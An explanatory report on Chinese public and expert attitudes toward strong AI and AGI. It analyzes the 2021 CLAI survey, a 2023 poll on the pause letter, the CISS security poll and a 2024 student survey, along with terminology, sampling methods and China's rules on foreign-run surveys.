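# Chinese public and expert attitudes to strong AI and artificial general intelligence: what surveys show and how to read them

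## What does "strong AI" mean in Chinese surveys, and who can ask the Chinese public about it?

Strong AI is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Since 2021, researchers have asked several groups of people in China whether such systems are possible, whether anyone should build them, and whether they would endanger humanity. Surveys with direct questions about strong AI are scarce. Polls about AI products or AI in general are much more common, and people often quote them as though they were about strong AI.

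Answers to the direct questions look hard to reconcile. Zeng and Sun's *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* surveyed 1,032 people online in 2021, and about two thirds said that strong AI poses a risk to human existence. In 2024, Corvino and Li's *Survey* put a similar statement to 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and about one sixth agreed. Yet international polls have also given China a reputation as the country most optimistic about AI, which has prompted titles such as The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026).

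The two teams' findings could differ without anyone having lied, because one team asked about "strong AI", the other asked about "machines with AI", and they reached different people. Neither surveyed a cross-section of the country, which is difficult to do in China and requires official permission for a foreign pollster.

### Narrow AI, AGI, superintelligence

Zeng Yi founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) in Beijing, where Kang Sun is a research fellow. Their survey used a fixed set of terms, given here with the usual Chinese equivalents.

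| Term | Chinese | Meaning in the CLAI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 狭义人工智能 | AI that can do specific tasks but cannot extend itself to other kinds |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 通用人工智能 | Autonomous AI at human level, able to complete every task that humans can |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 | AGI that has surpassed humans in all aspects of intelligence |
| Strong AI | 强人工智能 | AGI and superintelligence together |

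Zeng and Sun use "autonomous" for intelligence that can adapt to challenges from its surroundings. Animals have this intelligence to different degrees, and Zeng and Sun allow that AI could reach the level of one animal or another on the way to the human level.

The definition of AGI requires human-level intelligence "in all aspects", so a system that outdid people at mathematics and programming but could not manage housework would not qualify. "Strong AI" covers both human-level AI and superintelligence, which is a problem for questions about danger. Someone who thinks human-level AI is harmless but superintelligence is deadly can give only one answer about "strong AI", and readers cannot tell from the resulting percentage which of the two that person had in mind.

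Some respondents may also have had an older meaning of "strong AI" in mind. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. The CLAI definitions do not include consciousness, but some respondents who thought strong AI unachievable told Zeng and Sun that machines cannot generate consciousness or emotions. That objection applies more to Searle's claim than to strong AI as CLAI defines it.

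### What 通用人工智能 can mean

The everyday Chinese word for AI, 人工智能, came from Japanese in the mid-twentieth century. Urbanomic's *Translating Chinese AI* gives "humanmade intelligence" as the most faithful translation, which lacks the hint of artifice in "artificial". The difference probably has little effect on poll answers, since people rarely think about the parts of a word they use every day.

Qualifiers in front of the word name the other levels of AI. *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (Yang, 2025), a philosophical article on whether AI develops continuously, describes a common picture in which narrow AI becomes general intelligence and then superintelligence. Yang disputes that this progression is smooth, but the levels are the same ones that English-speaking writers use.

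The middle term, 通用人工智能, is ambiguous. 通用 means "general" or "all-purpose", so the term can refer either to AGI or to general-purpose AI, meaning a system that does many different things without matching people at all of them. Today's chatbots would qualify as general-purpose AI.

Specialists disagree about which reading is normal, even within Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" in their English version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with a leading AI scientist at Peking University. They explain in a note that Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. CSET analysts William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang take the opposite view in an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. Their team has studied thousands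 of Chinese AI documents, and they report that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They add that Pei Wang proposed the term for the same concept that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, was popularizing in English as AGI. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but worried that people would misconstrue the acronym "GAI".

Zhu's own usage fits poorly with the translators' choice, because he describes something much closer to a humanlike mind than to a versatile office tool. In the interview he says that general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and make decisions driven by its own values. He also describes a test for it inspired by the developmental testing of infants.

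Official texts are harder to interpret. China's State Council used the phrase in its 2017 plan for AI, in a list of theories for scientists to work on. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders it as "common AI", which few readers would connect with AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates the same words as "general artificial intelligence" and treats them as evidence that the state had AGI in view from the start. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists three possible English versions and cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which describes an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" but does not include human-level ability.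 The argument resumed in March 2026 over half a sentence in the new five-year plan about exploring paths to 通用人工智能. A commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* objected that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

Hannas and Chang's reading of thousands of documents is the stronger evidence for technical writing. It does not carry over to opinion polls, because both camps studied what scientists and officials write without asking members of the public what the phrase means to them.

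In the *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a yearly poll from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), respondents rated how threatening it would be to China if "uncontrolled" general and super AI became a reality. The Chinese version, *中国人的国际安全观* (2025), has 不受人类控制的通用人工智能和超级人工智能, literally general AI and super AI "not subject to human control". The mention of super AI nudges readers toward the AGI sense, but the item includes no definition, and a respondent could just as easily answer it while picturing a chatbot gone wrong.

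Translating questions from English into Chinese can also change their meaning. Corvino and Li wanted to ask about "transformative AI", an English term for AI that changes society on a very large scale. They could not translate it literally, so they used 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI", which is more familiar in Chinese. This term emphasizes how new the technology is more than its effects on the world.

### Convenience, quota and probability samples

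A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach or chose to take part. Zeng and Sun released their questionnaire publicly and shared it on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and more than a quarter of respondents worked in AI. Corvino and Li recruited through online boards open only to current students of the two universities and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. Samples like these can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it, but not how common it is in the country, as Corvino and Li say plainly of their own results. Adding more respondents of the same sort does not help.

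In a quota sample, the pollster recruits a set number of people from each group so that the sample matches the population on chosen traits. CISS surveyed adults online in July and September 2025, using the latest census to set quotas for sex, age, region, and urban or rural residence, and collected 2,000 valid responses. Quotas prevent the crudest distortions, such as a sample made up of students. The results reasonably approximate national opinion provided that, within each group, people who answer online surveys think like those who don't. That is a large assumption on a subject like AI, and matching on age or region doesn't test it.

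Pollsters draw a probability sample at random from a sampling frame, which is a list or map of the whole population. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes this as the ideal for survey research. For the American part of *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 poll, Pew Research Center used a panel it had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, which gave nearly every adult in the United States a chance of selection. Pollsters can calculate how far chance alone might have moved a result from the true figure only if they use this method. In the simplest case, the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 people and an even split, it is about three percentage points. The formula would give a similar margin for the CLAI figures, but that margin would be meaningless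 because those 1,032 people were not chosen at random.

Zeng and Sun, Corvino and Li, and CISS did not use probability samples. National random-sample surveys are expensive everywhere, and in China the organizations with the most experience running them across many countries also face a legal obstacle.

### Who may run a survey

A foreign university or polling firm must go through a specially licensed agency to survey people in China. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) require this for any survey that someone overseas commissions, funds, helps to conduct or is due to receive results from. The measures distinguish market surveys, which gather information on how goods and commercial services are performing, from social surveys, which cover everything else a researcher might learn by questionnaire, interview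 or observation. For a social survey, the agency must also get government approval for the project, which requires submitting the contract, research plan and questionnaire.

Under this division, asking customers whether they like an AI assistant is market research, while asking citizens whether AI threatens humanity is a social survey. The extra hurdle for social surveys may be one reason foreign-sponsored polls on products are easier to find than polls on AGI, though commercial demand would have the same effect.

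After approval, the agency may not change the project without going back to the authorities, and the front page of the questionnaire must show the license number and the name of the office that approved it. The measures also forbid surveys that might endanger national unity, leak state secrets, undermine social stability or spread "any cult or superstitions". Officials told a press conference at the time that the purpose was to protect national security and interests, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004). None of these prohibitions concerns technology, and a question about superintelligence seems less risky than one about religion or Taiwan.

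Penalties have grown since the 2004 measures, which capped fines at 30,000 yuan. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law* (2017) allow fines of up to 2 million yuan, or up to three times the illegal income if that income is at least 500,000 yuan. Local authorities still apply the system. The Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025), rules for officials who handle such applications, repeats the license and project approval requirements and gives officials seven working days to decide.

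Pew Research Center included China in its Global Attitudes Survey in spring 2016 but no longer polls the mainland. In *Measuring Religion in China* (2023), Pew says that it, "like other non-Chinese organizations, is not allowed to conduct surveys in China", and it relies there on data from Chinese academic projects such as the Chinese General Social Survey. The regulations do allow surveys through licensed agencies, so Pew seems to be describing the practice rather than the letter of the law. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted China to regulate AI, but mainland China was not among the 25.

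Some foreign researchers bypass China's official approval process for surveys, which Volos (2025), in *What Chinese Citizens Really Think About Their Country's Global Role*, calls "prohibitively complex". NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed Chinese views of the country's global role by telephone from outside China, using Mandarin-speaking interviewers trained in regional dialects. Volos, a NORC vice president, considers the sample nationally representative but concedes that people interested in public affairs may have been more likely to stay on the line. Corvino and Li surveyed students inside China on a much smaller scale. One of them told readers of *Survey* that the pair did everything themselves and that no one gave them trouble. The students were mostly amused, because personal surveys are so uncommon in China.

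Chinese institutions therefore supply much of the evidence, and they have their own purposes. CISS, for instance, says in its report that it aims to produce research that can inform policymakers and to explain and spread China's ideas and policy positions abroad.

The surveys that bear on Chinese views of advanced AI fall into a handful of families:

- CLAI's questionnaires, which ask about strong AI and, in a later round, about pausing the largest AI experiments.
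- Student polls, such as the one by Corvino and Li, which borrow questions from American surveys.
- The yearly CISS security survey, in which runaway general and super AI is one of 17 possible threats to China.
- Surveys of AI researchers, who give forecasts of when machines will reach human level.
- Domestic academic surveys of awareness and use, among them the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences data on city residents from 2019 and 2023 that Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, analyze.
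- International polls by commercial firms such as Ipsos, which put the same questions about AI's benefits and drawbacks to people in many countries.

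## What did the 2021 survey on strong AI ask, and what did it find?

Zeng and Sun ran their survey on strong AI from May 18 to July 14, 2021, and published the results in 2023. Most participants thought that strong AI is achievable and that humans should develop it. Most also thought that it poses an existential risk. Other writers have since cited the survey for this combination of views, and for a claim about dates that doesn't match the survey's numbers.

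The questionnaire had 13 questions, and participants could skip any of them. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI is achievable, whether humans should develop it and whether it poses existential risks to them. They also asked whether humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI, and whether it can live in harmony with humans. Participants also picked a date for its arrival and described in their own words the risks and benefits they expected.

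### Who took part

The team received 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, which left 1,032. The head counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Field | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI scholars | 14.15% | 146 |
| AI research and development | 14.73% | 152 |
| Other natural sciences | 27.33% | 282 |
| Humanities and social sciences | 5.33% | 55 |
| Other professions | 38.47% | 397 |

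About 29 percent of respondents worked in AI, a far larger share than in any national population. Zeng and Sun say they mainly reached young and middle-aged students and scholars connected with AI, along with people from other fields. They shared the survey link partly through WeChat Moments, where a post reaches the poster's own contacts, so many of the 397 people in "other professions" may have been friends or relatives of people in the field.

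Sixty-three participants held honors, such as fellowships, from one of four organizations: the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, the China Computer Federation, the Chinese Association of Automation and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research lab. These organizations invited them to take part. Huang Tiejun, then head of BAAI, joined early discussions about the survey and helped the team reach the other organizations.

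Huang already had a strong interest in the subject. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, traces his writing on machines that might surpass the human brain back to 2015. He was also one of seven co-authors on a 2021 paper. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) warned that humanity might face major security risks once AGI arrives. Its Chinese title uses 强人工智能 ("strong AI") where the English title uses AGI. Some of the invited experts may have been used to this narrower sense of "strong AI", which excludes superintelligence.

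Experts who care about AGI are also more likely to accept an invitation to answer questions about it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reviews an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which this happened. In that survey, 64 percent of the people they approached at an AGI conference responded, compared with 31 percent overall, and the AGI group typically predicted earlier dates. Zeng and Sun do not say how many honored experts declined to take part.

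### The main answers

| View | All participants | Honored experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI is achievable | Over 76% of those working in AI; other fields similar | 80.65% (50 of 62) |
| Humans should develop it | 77.13% (796 of 1,032) | 79.03% (49 of 62) |
| It poses an existential risk | 68.41% (706 of 1,032) | 72.13% (44 of 61) |
| Humans are willing to coexist with it | 68.51% or 68.99% | 75.81% (47 of 62) |
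| It can coexist with humans | 68.99% or 68.51% | 69.35% (43 of 62) |

Zeng and Sun swap the coexistence figures for all participants between two passages of their report, so both versions appear here. The difference is five people, so it doesn't matter which version is right. The experts' percentages are consistent with 62 or 61 respondents, which suggests that one of the 63 experts skipped these questions and another skipped the one about existential risk.

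Some participants who doubted that strong AI is achievable said that current technology is inadequate, or that the human brain is too complex for technology to reproduce. Others cited risk, ethics and public opinion, which are reasons not to build strong AI but have no bearing on whether it can be built. Some participants who answered that strong AI cannot be achieved may therefore have meant that it should not be built.

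A few honored experts raised more technical objections. One was that present scientific methods cannot reproduce how human intelligence forms. Another was that computer science still rests on mathematical logic and so cannot capture the probabilistic character of human society. The second objection is odd because the field had relied on statistical learning for years.

Support for developing strong AI was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64 percent. Zeng and Sun infer that these scholars worry more than others about ethics and safety. They may be right, but the group had only 55 members. Of these, 35 were in favor, and if eight more of them had said yes, the group's support would have been above the overall figure.

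The surplus of AI specialists in the survey cannot explain the majority in favor. Overall support is a weighted average of the five groups' figures, so changing the groups' proportions could not have brought it below the lowest figure, 63.64 percent. A different bias might explain the majority, because within every profession the people who opened the link were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored it.

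People outside AI were more likely than people in the field to answer yes to the question about existential risk. Specialists were overrepresented in the survey, which probably lowered the overall figure of 68.41 percent a little.

Zeng and Sun conclude that AI scholars, practitioners and honored experts were more optimistic than everyone else. For the honored experts, this doesn't fit well with their answers on danger, since a slightly larger share of them saw an existential risk than of participants as a whole. Each gap between the honored experts and the full sample represents only a small number of people. The difference is two or three experts on existential risk, and about four on whether humans are willing to coexist with strong AI, where Zeng and Sun call the experts' figure "clearly higher".

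### Fears and hopes in participants' own words

Participants mentioned loss of control more than any other risk. They wrote that strong AI might challenge or even destroy humanity, and some imagined it enslaving people or ruling over them as a "machine tyranny". Zeng and Sun say that "most" participants also worried about unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, and unfairness. But they give no counts for the answers about risk, so readers cannot tell how much less often participants mentioned unemployment than loss of control.

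The honored experts' reasons for seeing a threat to human existence also appear in Western writing on AI safety. They mentioned the lack of trustworthy guarantees, humans' inability to constrain such a system, and competition for resources. They also worried that it might become self-aware or attack people who do not share its ideology. In their paper of the same year, Liu and colleagues similarly name uncontrollable autonomous consciousness in an AI as one of three sources of danger, along with models that nobody can interpret and unreliable algorithms and hardware.

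Zeng and Sun report that 73.06 percent of participants named at least one benefit of strong AI, while 22.97 percent left the question blank. The other 3.97 percent said that there were no benefits, that the benefits were unclear or that the harms were greater. Participants most often hoped that strong AI would raise productivity by replacing or extending human abilities in mental labor and repetitive work. Others hoped for a more convenient life, machines that do dangerous jobs or the exploration of unknown fields. A few expected strong AI to make people lazier.

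About 95 percent of those who answered said something positive. But respondents were asked only what the benefits of strong AI are, and those who could think of none might easily have left the answer blank.

### Fruit flies, rats and the year 2030

Zeng and Sun also report how the honored experts answered a question about the highest animal level that autonomous AI, meaning AI that adapts to its surroundings, will reach by 2030. The options included *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long that biologists use to study simple nervous systems, and the marmoset, a small monkey.

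| Highest level by 2030 | Share | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI is impossible | 6.45% | 4 |
| None before 2030 | 27.42% | 17 |
| *C. elegans* | 8.06% | 5 |
| Fruit fly | 20.97% | 13 |
| Zebrafish | 8.06% | 5 |
| Rat | 16.13% | 10 |
| Marmoset | 8.06% | 5 |
| Human | 4.84% | 3 |

Two thirds of the experts expected autonomous AI to reach at least the level of a worm by 2030. On the scale from "impossible" to "human", the median answer was the fruit fly. Only three experts expected human level by 2030, so although the experts were confident that strong AI is achievable, they had modest expectations for the decade ahead.

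The scale assumes that AI will pass through roughly the same stages as animal evolution, but progress since the survey has not followed that order. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that by 2023 Huang was pointing out that large language models had more general knowledge than any individual human. These models cannot forage or flee from a predator, so it is hard to say whether they rank above or below a rat on the scale.

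### The 90 percent that was not about 2120

The survey asked all participants when they expected strong AI to arrive. They chose from a series of dates ending with "after 2120", or said never. Most did not expect it within ten years. The most common answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120".

Zeng and Sun then added up the answers from the earliest date to the last, "after 2120." The total, which includes everyone who named a date, was 89.08 percent for all participants and 87.88 percent for AI scholars and developers. The rest, 10.92 percent of all participants and 12.12 percent of the AI group, must have chosen never.

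Suppose that of 100 people, 35 choose 2050, 25 choose "after 2120", 29 choose other dates and 11 choose never. The running total at the last date, "after 2120", is 89 because it includes everyone who chose any date, although only 25 chose that one.

In their list of key findings, however, Zeng and Sun write that around 90 percent of participants believe "after 2120" would be "even more promising". Readers have understandably misread this as meaning that nearly everyone expects to wait a century or more. Corvino and Li make the same mistake when they compare their own student survey with this one, writing that around 90 percent believed strong AI would appear only after 2120.

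Nine in ten participants cannot have chosen "after 2120", because 2050 was the most popular answer. The two answers together made up at most 89.08 percent of responses, so fewer than 45 percent of participants chose "after 2120". About nine in ten expected strong AI to arrive at some point, and about one in ten expected it never to arrive.

The timing answers also fit poorly with the feasibility answers. Up to 24 percent of the AI scholars and developers did not say that strong AI is achievable, but only 12 percent chose "never" when asked for a date. Some apparently doubted that it could be achieved but still gave a date. They may have meant that today's methods will not produce strong AI, or used "after 2120" as a polite way of saying "never".

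Zeng and Sun emphasize that people in AI and other natural sciences chose "never" more often than people in the humanities and other professions. They take this as a sign that some specialists see a huge gap between current technology and strong AI. The specialists who chose "never" may well see such a gap, but people in AI were only slightly more likely to choose it than the sample as a whole (12.12 percent versus 10.92 percent).

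### The comparison with Walsh

Zeng and Sun also conclude that Chinese participants expected strong AI somewhat later than experts abroad. They base this on a survey by Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, citing its 2018 journal version. As they describe it, 90 percent of AI scholars expected strong AI around 2109, and 90 percent of automation and robotics scholars leaned toward 2118.

Walsh got a different result in early 2017, when he asked 200 authors from two AI conferences and 101 robotics experts when computers would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each gave the dates by which they thought the chance of this would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. For each percentage, he took the median date, with half the group's answers earlier and half later.

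| Chance that computers can do most professions | AI experts (median) | Robotics experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 |

The 90 percent is how confident each expert had to be, but Zeng and Sun treated it as a share of experts. About half of the AI experts Walsh surveyed named 2109 or earlier as the year by which they were 90 percent sure strong AI would arrive. The Chinese figure of 87.88 percent is the share of people who named any date at all. Because the two numbers measure different things, comparing them doesn't show which group expected strong AI sooner.

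Comparing the 50 percent dates would be somewhat fairer, because someone asked for a single date probably picks one that seems about as likely to be too early as too late. On that basis, the most popular Chinese answer, 2050, is earlier than the AI experts' 2061. This is also weak evidence, because the most popular answer can be far from the median and most of the Chinese participants did not work in AI. Walsh's non-experts, who were readers of a news website, gave a median of 2039. He also asked about an easier target, since a computer that can do most professions need not match humans in every respect. The figures do not support the claim of a Chinese delay, but the surveys differ too much to prove the reverse.

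Zeng and Sun compare their results with a 2016 survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. Walsh reports that 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Zeng and Sun add the first two shares and say that 75 percent thought superintelligence could happen. This is a running total like their own 89.08 percent, but here they interpret it correctly.

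They compare this 75 percent with the 76 percent of Chinese AI specialists who called strong AI achievable, and find the results consistent. But Etzioni's figure came from a question about dates, and the comparable Chinese figure was 87.88 percent, so the American association's fellows said "never" about twice as often as the Chinese respondents. However, the fellows were asked only about superintelligence, while human-level AI would have been enough to count as strong AI in the Chinese survey.

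### Seeing an existential risk and favoring development

Zeng and Sun do not report how many people both saw an existential risk and favored developing strong AI. However, 796 people favored development and 706 saw the risk, a total of 1,502 in a sample of 1,032, so at least 470 people held both views. That minimum is 45.5 percent of the sample and two thirds of those who saw an existential risk. It is less certain that a majority of the whole sample held both views. The share would be about 53 percent if the two answers were unrelated, and lower if worried people were less likely to favor development. By the same calculation, at least 30 of the 44 honored experts who saw an existential risk also wanted strong AI.

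One explanation is that people could agree with the risk statement without thinking catastrophe was likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent can agree that strong AI "poses existential risks", and so can someone who puts it at 60 percent. At least 381 people, more than a third of the sample, said both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it can coexist harmoniously with humans. This suggests that many participants were nearer the low end, since someone sure of extinction could not consistently give both answers.

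Asking for probabilities helps with this, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did so when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But probabilities don't show what respondents were imagining. Tim van Erven, who took part in that survey, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when, and that the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. The Chinese questionnaire defined strong AI and let participants describe the dangers themselves, but it gave them no way to say how likely the danger was.

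Participants also expected large benefits from strong AI. The honored experts hoped that it would raise productivity, help prevent natural disasters and strengthen humanity's capacity to survive. Someone with these hopes may reasonably decide that strong AI, despite its own danger to survival, would protect humanity from enough other dangers to make it safer on balance.

Another possibility is that people thought humans could control the danger. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) reproduces the executive summary of a study by Concordia, a Beijing AI safety organization. Concordia infers from what is apparently the same survey that people seem to think existential risks are controllable, since they see those risks but still want AGI. Some participants did say that harmonious coexistence would depend mainly on humans. But participants mentioned loss of control more than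 any other fear, which would be odd if they were confident of control. Concordia's reading probably fits some of the 470 or more, and others may have accepted a risk that they did not know how to manage.

Huang has publicly defended a position of this kind, though nothing shows whether or how he answered the questionnaire. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an interviewer asked him whether it was contradictory to push for both capability and safety. He replied that one should not blunt a spear for fear of its sharpness but should build stronger shields. He has also called for putting as much into responding to the risks as into development, though he doubted this would happen.

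Participants may also have found the combination easier because most of them did not expect strong AI within ten years, which left time to work on safety first. The question of whether humans should develop it set no conditions, so people who answered yes could have meant "start now" or "yes, once we know how to keep it safe". Zeng and Sun's conclusions are closer to the second meaning. They want research on the ethical problems to begin well in advance, because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready before strong AI is.

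### Answers from before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the survey closed. Zeng and Sun consider the early date an advantage. They say that fewer people were discussing strong AI and AGI in 2021, so the answers better reflect what participants originally thought. They have a point, since the headlines of 2023 could not have influenced the answers. But people who had hardly considered the subject may have had no settled view to report, and some of them probably formed one on the spot from the survey's definitions.

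Expert debate in China has changed considerably since then. According to Concordia's summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, the country's two leading AI conferences did not yet have dedicated sessions on the dangers of the most advanced AI after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. By 2023, these dangers were commonly debated. China founded an AI safety institute in June 2025, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao among the institute's leaders.

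The answers about timing are the most outdated, because participants gave them before most people had talked to a capable language model. The answers on risk and development may have held up better, but only a new survey that asked a similar group the same questions could show that. For now, the figures are a baseline for 2021. The 77 percent figure is weak evidence of current Chinese support for AGI, because the answers are more than five years old and came from people who chose to take part.

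The question about development has also become harder to answer with a single yes or no. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and Yao signed it. A person could sign it and still want human-level AI, which the 2021 survey grouped with superintelligence.

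## What have later surveys in China found about AGI, catastrophe and a pause in development?

Nobody seems to have asked a Chinese sample the 2021 questions again, but three later surveys cover some of the same topics. In 2023, about a third of respondents favored a six-month pause on large AI systems, and a similar share of students did in 2024. Few of those students thought that AI threatens the human race. In a 2025 poll with national quotas, just under 30% of adults rated uncontrolled AGI as a high threat to China.

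### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and some professionals in China. CLAI's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), by Zeng, Sun and two colleagues, reports an anonymous online survey of what other people in China thought of the proposal. By April 4, about a week after the letter appeared, 566 people from most of the country's provinces had responded.

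The respondents knew far more about AI than most people in China did. Ninety-two percent had heard of "giant AI models" before taking part, and 85 percent had used a product based on one at least occasionally. ChatGPT had been released only four months earlier, so both figures must have been much lower in the country as a whole.

The head counts below follow from the published percentages, and the last row is what remains of the 566.

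| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Supports pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Supports a six-month pause on all large-model research | 5.65% | 32 |
| Does not support a pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| Does not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Other or no answer | 6.89% | 39 |

CLAI combines the two kinds of pause and reports 33.04 percent in favor and 30.57 percent opposed. This apparent narrow lead for a pause depends on how one counts the 167 people who did not believe a pause would be effective. Some of them may still want one. But CLAI lists their reasons together with those of the opponents, and several of these reasons sound like opposition. Counting all 167 as opponents would give 340 people against a pause and 187 in favor.

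Corvino and Li cite this survey but report only the two shares in favor, so their readers could easily conclude that two thirds of the respondents were opposed.

Only 32 people wanted to stop all research on large models. Chinese companies had not yet matched GPT-4, so a halt to training anything stronger would have held back American laboratories first. A halt to all large-model research would have stopped Chinese laboratories too. Some respondents may have had this in mind, and others may have thought a total halt excessive. The comments that CLAI reports do not show which explanation is right.

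Supporters of a pause gave reasons similar to the fears participants had described in 2021. They mentioned loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence, and they worried that nobody can explain how a model like GPT-4 reaches its answers. Some asked what people should do if a large model became conscious. Another group was more concerned about regulation than about the models, saying that development was too fast and that there was no effective way to oversee it yet. CLAI reports that 0.15 percent of participants saw large models as dangerous as a tool of competition between nations, but 0.15 percent of a sample of 566 is less than one person.

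Among the opponents and doubters, some said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, or that society should respond to the challenges without stopping development. Others thought a real stop was impossible and called the letter "just a show". A few thought the technology was overrated throughout the debate. They believed that large models do not lead to real intelligence and that the state should not favor them when it invests.

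People who worked on large models were the most opposed. CLAI describes the figure, 45.71 percent, in two incompatible ways, once as the share of these practitioners who were opposed and once as their share of all opponents. Only the first fits the numbers, because 32 out of 70 practitioners is 45.71 percent, and no whole number out of 173 opponents gives that percentage. More than 27 percent of the practitioners still supported one of the two kinds of pause, even though the letter would have interrupted their work.

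Support was higher in the humanities and social sciences, in psychology and cognitive science, and in health, biology and neuroscience. Some of these groups were very small. CLAI reports that 23.52 percent of respondents in psychology and cognitive science expected large models to have a negative effect on society, which would be four people out of 17.

### Rules for every large model

Respondents agreed much more about rules than about a pause. CLAI asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large AI model used in "social services", which probably means services for society at large, not just welfare. Overall, 514 people (90.81 percent) said yes, compared with 81.43 percent of those who worked on large models.

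The question was about models in use, not the training of more powerful ones, and it mentioned no drawbacks. Someone could say yes without wanting any laboratory to slow down. The question also did not specify what the framework would contain, so the 514 may have disagreed about what the rules should require.

In CLAI, 143 of the 173 opponents of a pause (83 percent) wanted mandatory rules, compared with 94 percent of the other respondents. This gives little support to its conclusion that opponents see such rules as "the key to solving the problem". If people had favored rules mainly as a substitute for a pause, opponents of a pause should have been more likely than the others to want them.

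About 84 percent of respondents also expected continued research on and use of large models to affect them positively, and 86 percent expected a positive effect on society. Only 79 people in the whole sample did not expect society to benefit, so at least 108 of the 187 supporters of a pause did. Views were similarly mixed in 2021, when many participants wanted strong AI despite seeing an existential risk in it.

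CLAI did not report asking how likely a catastrophe was. Threats to human existence came up only in the comments, where some supporters of a pause mentioned them, but CLAI did not report how many.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

A year later, on April 18–20, 2024, Corvino and Li asked their 1,028 students a broader set of questions. Nearly 60 percent of the respondents were men. Neither university publishes its sex ratio, so they estimated it from department announcements and other indirect sources. They estimated a ratio of about 60 men to 40 women and left the results unweighted.

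| Statement or question | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI systems worldwide for at least six months | 35.16% | 43.29% | 21% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.49% | 12.46% |
| Worried about AI's effects on own life | 31.2% | 49.12% | 20.13% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.03% | 8.65% |
| AI will be developed safely without US-China cooperation | 25.68% | 60.7% | 13.62% |
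| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.32% | 63.71% | 18.97% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.59% | 17.51% |

The summary at the top of the web version gets two of these results badly wrong because it has lost the digits before the decimal point. It lists support for regulation as 31 percent and the share who doubted that AI would be safe without cooperation as 7 percent.

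Thirty-five percent of the students supported a pause, close to the 33 percent that CLAI found, but the questions differed. Corvino and Li did not name a threshold such as GPT-4, and they specified that the pause would be worldwide, so students did not have to weigh the risk of China stopping alone. They also did not offer an option for people who thought a pause would not work, and some of the 43 percent who disagreed may have held that view.

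Twice as many students favored a pause as saw AI as a threat to the human race, so at least half of those who favored one must have had other reasons. Corvino and Li did not ask what these were, but when the students ranked the risks of AI by how concerning they were, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, with 26.64 percent of first choices.

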